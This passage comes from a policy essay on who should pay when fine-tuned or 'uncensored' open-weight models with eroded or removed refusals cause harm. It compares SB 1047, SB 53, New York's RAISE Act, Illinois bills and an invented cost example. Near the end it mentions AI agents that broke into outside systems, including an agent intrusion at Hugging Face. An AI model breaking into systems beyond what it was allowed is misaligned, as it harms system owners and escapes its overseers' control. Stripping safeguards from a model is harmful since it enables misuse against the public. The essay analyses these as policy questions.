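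Winning against such a company may not produce much money. Character Technologies, once valued at a billion dollars, is now bankrupt after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and trouble earning revenue (Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). The operators of the 52 commercial websites that Lin and colleagues linked to uncensored models are probably much smaller. Injured people therefore have a reason to seek damages from a developer further up the supply chain that can pay. The jury in *Hoover* similarly assigned most of the fault to the manufacturers and sellers.

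Lack of intent would not protect the firm that eroded the safeguards by accident. Suppose the company behind the homework app had fine-tuned Larch itself, on maths problems, and a pupil was hurt after following the app's answer to a dangerous question. An American jury could find the company careless for offering the app to 14-year-olds without checking which requests it refused. In Europe, the pupil would not need to prove carelessness, and the court would take the users' age into account. The directive allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would probably fail here, because researchers have described this kind of erosion since 2023 and a short test would have revealed it.

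The app's maker also has the best chance of sharing the cost with Alder, the original developer. In New York, the pupil could sue Alder for failing to warn about erosion and argue that refusals which fail during ordinary fine-tuning were defective from the start. In Europe, Alder could be liable as the maker of a defective component if it had supplied Larch commercially, and the pupil could then recover the full amount from either company. If Larch was exempt as free software, the app's maker would pay alone.

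If no liable party can be found, or those found are insolvent, the directive allows member states to compensate injured people through a national scheme but does not require them to set one up.

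## Should the first developer answer for derivatives? California's SB 1047 and later proposals

Existing liability rules don't make clear when a model's original developer should pay for harm involving a version someone else modified. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care over such versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the state laws that followed barely address models others have modified. The case for making the original developer pay is strongest for highly capable models, whose derivatives could contribute to a disaster. It is weak when a modification accidentally erodes safeguards, because the modifier can usually prevent that more easily than the developer can.

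### Which models SB 1047 covered

*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. Training Larch, the invented 8-billion-parameter model, took less than 1% of that computation. Meta reported that training its largest Llama model at the time took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the bill would have covered few, if any, of the open-weight models then in circulation.

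A "covered model derivative" could be a copy that was unmodified, combined with other software, changed by means other than fine-tuning, or fine-tuned with at most 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The bill's definition of a modification included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior", so legislators clearly had uncensored models in mind.

Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with a developer's full duties. For a model trained with just over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that threshold was 30% of the original computation, close to Europe's one-third rule. But the threshold was fixed, so for a model trained with ten times as much computation, it was only 3%.

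Removing refusals takes far less computation than either threshold. Below these thresholds, the European rule leaves most modified versions without a provider of their own, while SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take care over them.

The bill's wording could have undermined this. It counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which almost no fine-tune does. Read literally, the bill treated an uncensored model as a derivative if it was made by editing the weights directly, but not if it was made by cheap fine-tuning. This was probably a drafting mistake. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, described an earlier version in which a fine-tune stayed a derivative until it reached the computation threshold. The final bill also required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, so a judge might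 well have ignored the literal reading.

### Reasonable care over other people's versions

Some of the developer's duties applied only to derivatives it controlled, not to copies on other people's computers. It had to protect the derivatives it controlled from unsafe changes, be able to shut them down, and report safety incidents involving them within 72 hours.

Other duties had no such limit. The developer had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and explain how its tests accounted for later modifications. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to add safeguards that would prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling such harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. It also had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as possible, that investigators could trace a derivative's actions to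 it.

Critical harm meant catastrophes, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill would not have covered the pupil injured after using the homework app, even if Larch had been large enough to fall under it.

Reasonable care is less demanding than strict liability. A developer that had tested its model properly and chosen sensible safeguards would not have broken the law merely because a derivative later caused a disaster. A court could judge the developer's precautions by comparing them with those of companies that had similarly powerful models.

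Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have sued for damages and, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a penalty. For a first violation, the penalty could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or up to $10 million if that computation cost $100 million. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under it to users. Meta's Llama licence, which makes licensees cover certain claims against Meta, therefore could not have protected Meta from a claim under SB 1047.

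Even SB 1047 would not have required anyone to repair a derivative. The developer would have had to review its safeguards every year, but its main duties for versions outside its control concerned what it did before release.

### The veto and smaller models

Newsom objected to defining dangerous models by their size and cost. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) warns that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

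That is a reasonable objection to using size as a test of danger, and the market for uncensored models supports it, since most of them are far too small to have been covered. But it is not an objection to making developers consider derivatives. A legislature could keep the duty of care and set the threshold by what a model can do, such as how well it finds security flaws. This would require better tests and more work from regulators than counting the operations used in training.

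### What the later state laws leave out

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, he calls the first a liability law and the second a transparency law. SB 53 makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it has no category for derivatives. Its definitions, reproduced by Counsel Stack, count someone as a frontier developer only if they used, or intend to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations themselves. A person who spends an afternoon removing a frontier model's refusals does not meet that threshold.

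Under SB 53, a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights may still have to consider what people could do after changing them. The law defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify, and catastrophic risk includes risk from deployment.

Under SB 53, a developer's duty to report harm involving a modified model may depend on the model's licence. The law counts unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a reportable incident if it results in death or injury. If the licence banned removing safeguards, as Llama 4's does, a fatal incident involving an uncensored version might qualify. Under Apache 2.0, the modification would be harder to call unauthorised, though the developer might still have to report the incident if it met the law's separate definition of a catastrophe.

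New York's RAISE Act originally dealt with other people's actions more directly. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 6953-B*, passed in 2025, a developer was responsible for harm by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through different design, security or safety procedures. This test would have suited deliberate removal of safeguards well, because removal is easy to foresee and the dispute would have been about what the developer could have done.

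Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced most of the text with wording close to California's. It removed the limits based on probable consequences and substantial factors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment also removed the Act's coverage of smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model.

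The amended Act (New York State Assembly, *Assembly Bill 9449*, 2026) preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. It also gives injured people no new right to sue. In a lawsuit over an uncensored derivative, the developer could therefore still blame the modifier, and the court would decide who was responsible under existing law.

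Illinois legislators briefly considered an explicit answer. On 19 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) stating that a model's original trainer is not the "frontier developer" of a version created by an unaffiliated person. The person who created that version would be its frontier developer if they met the law's definition for it. Two days later Edly-Allen filed a further *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* to delete the two sentences containing these rules, and the version that the Senate passed, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, omits them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

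The deletion does not make original developers liable for derivatives. The Illinois law is about publishing safety plans, undergoing audits and reporting incidents, and it creates no private right to sue. But the deletion made it less clear whether someone who slightly fine-tunes a frontier model counts as having trained one. The law counts both the original training and later fine-tuning towards 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it lacks California's wording about how much computation the person has used. A regulator could argue that such a person has trained a frontier model, but a court would probably reject this because it would bring hobbyists under rules meant for the largest laboratories.

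### The federal bill's definition of a modification

The AI LEAD Act, a liability bill before the US Senate, would let people sue over products that are unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", according to the text on Congress.wiki. A deployer that substantially modified a product could also be liable as its developer. However, the Senate Judiciary Committee's text counts a change as substantial only if the original developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it.

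That definition could produce the wrong result for open-weight models. Developers anticipate that someone will remove a popular model's refusals, and permissive licences authorise it. A company that removed them and sold access to the modified model could therefore argue that its change was not substantial. The original developer, which had supplied working refusals, might then be easier to sue as a developer than the company that removed them. Congress could avoid this by treating the deliberate removal of a safeguard as substantial even if the developer anticipated it.

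### The argument for charging the original developer

The economic argument behind proposals like SB 1047 has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Liability for a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply.
2. The original developer can test how its model behaves after tampering, and can harden the model before release.
3. So the original developer should bear some of the cost when a derivative causes harm.

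The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the first premise in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If one person can prevent a $1,000 loss for $10 and another can prevent it for $500, making the first person liable gives them a reason to spend the $10. The rule is meant to reduce the combined cost of accidents and precautions, so liability does not depend on who is most to blame.

The person who can prevent harm at the lowest cost may not respond to liability. A hobbyist could prevent all harm from an uncensored model, at almost no expense, by not publishing it. But the threat of a lawsuit won't deter someone who can't be identified or has no money to lose, and suing them won't compensate anyone. The premise should therefore be that liability falls on whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost among the people it can influence. That is often a company, so the rule can look like a search for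 whoever has the most money. It is fair only if the company could have prevented some of the harm.

The second premise combines testing, which is fairly easy, with hardening, which is difficult. A developer can test its own model by removing the refusals and seeing what the model will then do. But no known form of refusal training reliably survives someone determined to remove it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better for some subjects, but it can also remove useful abilities. For example, a model that cannot recognise a security flaw will not help anyone fix it. WYSU quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that features useful in medicine or research can also be repurposed for harm.

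Keeping the weights private is the only effective precaution against some dangers. Making the developer liable for those dangers would discourage open release without making the models that are still released any safer. Whether discouraging release is desirable depends on how dangerous the model is.

The main objection to this conclusion is that a developer that gives away a model receives only part of the benefit, but full liability would make it pay for all of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release is worth $50 million to the public, including $5 million to the developer, and causes $10 million of expected harm. The public would gain $40 million overall, but a fully liable developer would expect to lose $5 million, so it would keep the model private. Researchers, small companies and security teams would lose a tool because others might misuse it.

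SB 1047 would have reduced this problem, but not eliminated it, by requiring only reasonable care. No one knew what reasonable care meant for a model whose refusals anyone could remove, and a cautious company might have decided that it meant not publishing the model. A state law would also have been easier to enforce against Meta or Google than against Alibaba or Z.ai, so people who wanted an uncensored model might have started with a Chinese one.

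These objections rule out a general rule that developers are liable for whatever happens to their models, but not a narrower duty to test a highly capable model with its refusals removed, use hardening methods that work at a reasonable cost, and publish the weights only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

### An invented example

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose 500 people have fine-tuned Larch for ordinary purposes and accidentally weakened its refusals. Each version has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing an injury that costs $2 million. The expected harm is $2,000 per version, or $1 million in all. Another 50 people have published uncensored versions, each with a 1 in 50 chance of contributing to a harm of the same size. Their expected harm is $40,000 per version, or $2 million in all.

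Alder, Larch's developer, could spend $600,000 to make the refusals harder to damage. People who erode them by accident could spend $300 each on testing and repairing their versions. For people who remove them deliberately, the modifiers' row in the table shows the cost of finding and suing those within reach, and how much harm that would deter. The hub would have to test all 500 ordinary fine-tunes to find erosion, but could find uncensored models through reports, because their makers advertise them. Deployers could add a filter for $1,000 per version, although few people who want an uncensored model use one through a deployer.

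| Who acts | Cost for erosion | Harm prevented | Cost for deliberate removal | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $600,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Modifiers | $150,000 | $800,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Hub | $450,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| Deployers | $500,000 | $700,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Modifiers can prevent harm from accidental erosion of safeguards most cheaply. They spend 19 cents per dollar of harm prevented, compared with 71 cents for deployers, 75 cents for the hub and $1.20 for Alder. For deliberate removal, the hub is cheapest at about 13 cents, compared with 50 cents for deployers, 75 cents for action against the modifiers and $1 for Alder.

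Alder looks expensive in both cases, but it would pay the $600,000 for hardening only once and reduce both kinds of harm. If nobody else acted, hardening would prevent $1.1 million of harm and so be worthwhile. If the modifiers tested their versions and the hub removed the uncensored ones, hardening would prevent another $100,000 of harm from erosion and $360,000 from deliberate removal, assuming that the measures work independently. The total of $460,000 is less than hardening would cost.

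Alder could still do something cheaper, such as spending $50,000 on a simple safety test and a patch that halved the modifiers' costs. That would save them $75,000, and more of them would probably test. But modifiers would have to be able to use the patch without much extra work, and Han and Takahashi's mixed results suggest that making such a patch is not easy.

The answer for deliberate removal depends heavily on whether takedowns last. The table assumes that the hub prevents 40% of the harm. If people quickly uploaded new copies and takedowns prevented only 4%, the hub would spend $1.25 per dollar of harm prevented. Alder's hardening would then be worth its cost, because it would prevent about $676,000 of harm beyond what the modifiers and hub prevented. Nobody has measured how often deleted models return, so a legislature choosing between these rules would have to guess one of the most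 important numbers.

The result changes again if the model is more capable. Suppose each uncensored version also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster, adding $50 million to the expected harm. Even if the hub prevented 40% of that, hardening that stopped 30% of the remaining harm would save $9 million, fifteen times its cost. This is the best reason to give original developers more responsibility as their models become more capable, while leaving responsibility for furniture-shop chatbots with the people who fine-tune them.

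### Other ways to divide the cost

Making the modifier solely responsible is the simplest alternative. The deleted Illinois sentences took roughly this approach to safety reporting, and New York's substantial modification defence often has a similar effect on claims about a product's design. This approach suits a business that erodes refusals and can afford a test, but it does little about an anonymous hobbyist. Regulators would also have to supervise a very large group, since 10a Labs found more than a thousand producers of uncensored models alone.

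Responsibility could instead fall on the deployer, which chooses the model, knows its users and is usually a business that can be sued. Europe's new product liability rules come close to this when a company builds free software into a commercial app. Deployers can also refuse to use models that their makers have not tested, which would encourage modifiers to test. But this approach fails when people download a model and run it privately, as many users of uncensored models do.

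A hub could become liable only after someone notified it of a dangerous model and it failed to act. The EU's Digital Services Act already works this way for illegal content. WYSU reports that the International AI Safety Report suggests hubs could limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. Notice-based liability works best for models whose uploaders are open about their purpose, and accidental erosion of safeguards would rarely prompt a notice. A hub that feared liability might also delete legitimate security models whenever anyone complained.

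The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil-society groups, recommends dividing responsibility for reducing risk among the companies that train models, the people who adapt them, hosting services and application developers (*Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, 2024). Its earlier *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) notes that US state legislatures were considering who should be liable for downstream changes. The invented example supports dividing responsibility, because different people are best placed to prevent erosion and removal.

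Damages are harder to divide than precautions. Suppose a jury awards a victim $2 million and assigns 90% of the fault to a hobbyist who cannot pay and 10% to Alder. If each defendant owes only its own share, the victim receives $200,000. If each can be held liable for the full amount, Alder pays all $2 million. A legislature could choose a rule in between, such as making a developer cover unpaid shares only if it failed to take reasonable care.

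European politicians are also debating how to divide responsibility. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who supports a renewed European approach, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal of a proposed AI liability directive. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's technology policy, has maintained that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests prompted that debate, so a new proposal might not cover derivatives at all.

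Insurance or a compensation fund could pay victims when no responsible person can. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance and awarding heavier damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of uninsurable catastrophe. An insurer might charge less for a model that had passed tampering tests, which would reward precautions before anyone was hurt. However, insurers have little history to use in pricing such risks, and a hobbyist would probably ignore the requirement.

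The United States compensates people for certain vaccine injuries from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. A similar fund for AI could collect money from large developers and commercial hosts and pay victims who could not identify who had modified the model. But if every company paid the same rate, none would have a financial reason to be more careful. The fund's managers would also have to decide whether a model had contributed to an injury.

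Some proposals would protect developers instead. Illinois bill SB 3444 would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and transparency report and followed the protocol. That would give companies certainty and limit the effect of liability on open release. But a developer that met these conditions could carelessly overlook an easy way to harden its model and owe nothing. Victims would have to seek compensation from the modifier or the person who misused the model.

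The least interventionist answer is to rely on existing criminal law. *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has argued that current cybercrime laws are probably sufficient for AI. At a conference in Washington on 16 September 2026, he rejected the idea that nobody is responsible when an AI agent carries out an attack. He wanted whoever is responsible to be "actually accountable", White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*.

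Delangue was talking about autonomous agents, not derivatives, after one of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* reports that he also called for a new rule requiring companies to disclose such attacks. His company would benefit if the law held attackers responsible and left hubs alone, but that does not make the position wrong. Prosecuting someone who uses an uncensored model to attack a hospital puts the blame where most people would want it.

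Criminal law is much less useful for dealing with what happens before the attack. It gives Alder no particular reason to harden Larch, and it rarely provides enough money to compensate victims. It also does almost nothing for the pupil injured after using the homework app, because Mira committed no crime by fine-tuning a model on conversations about furniture.
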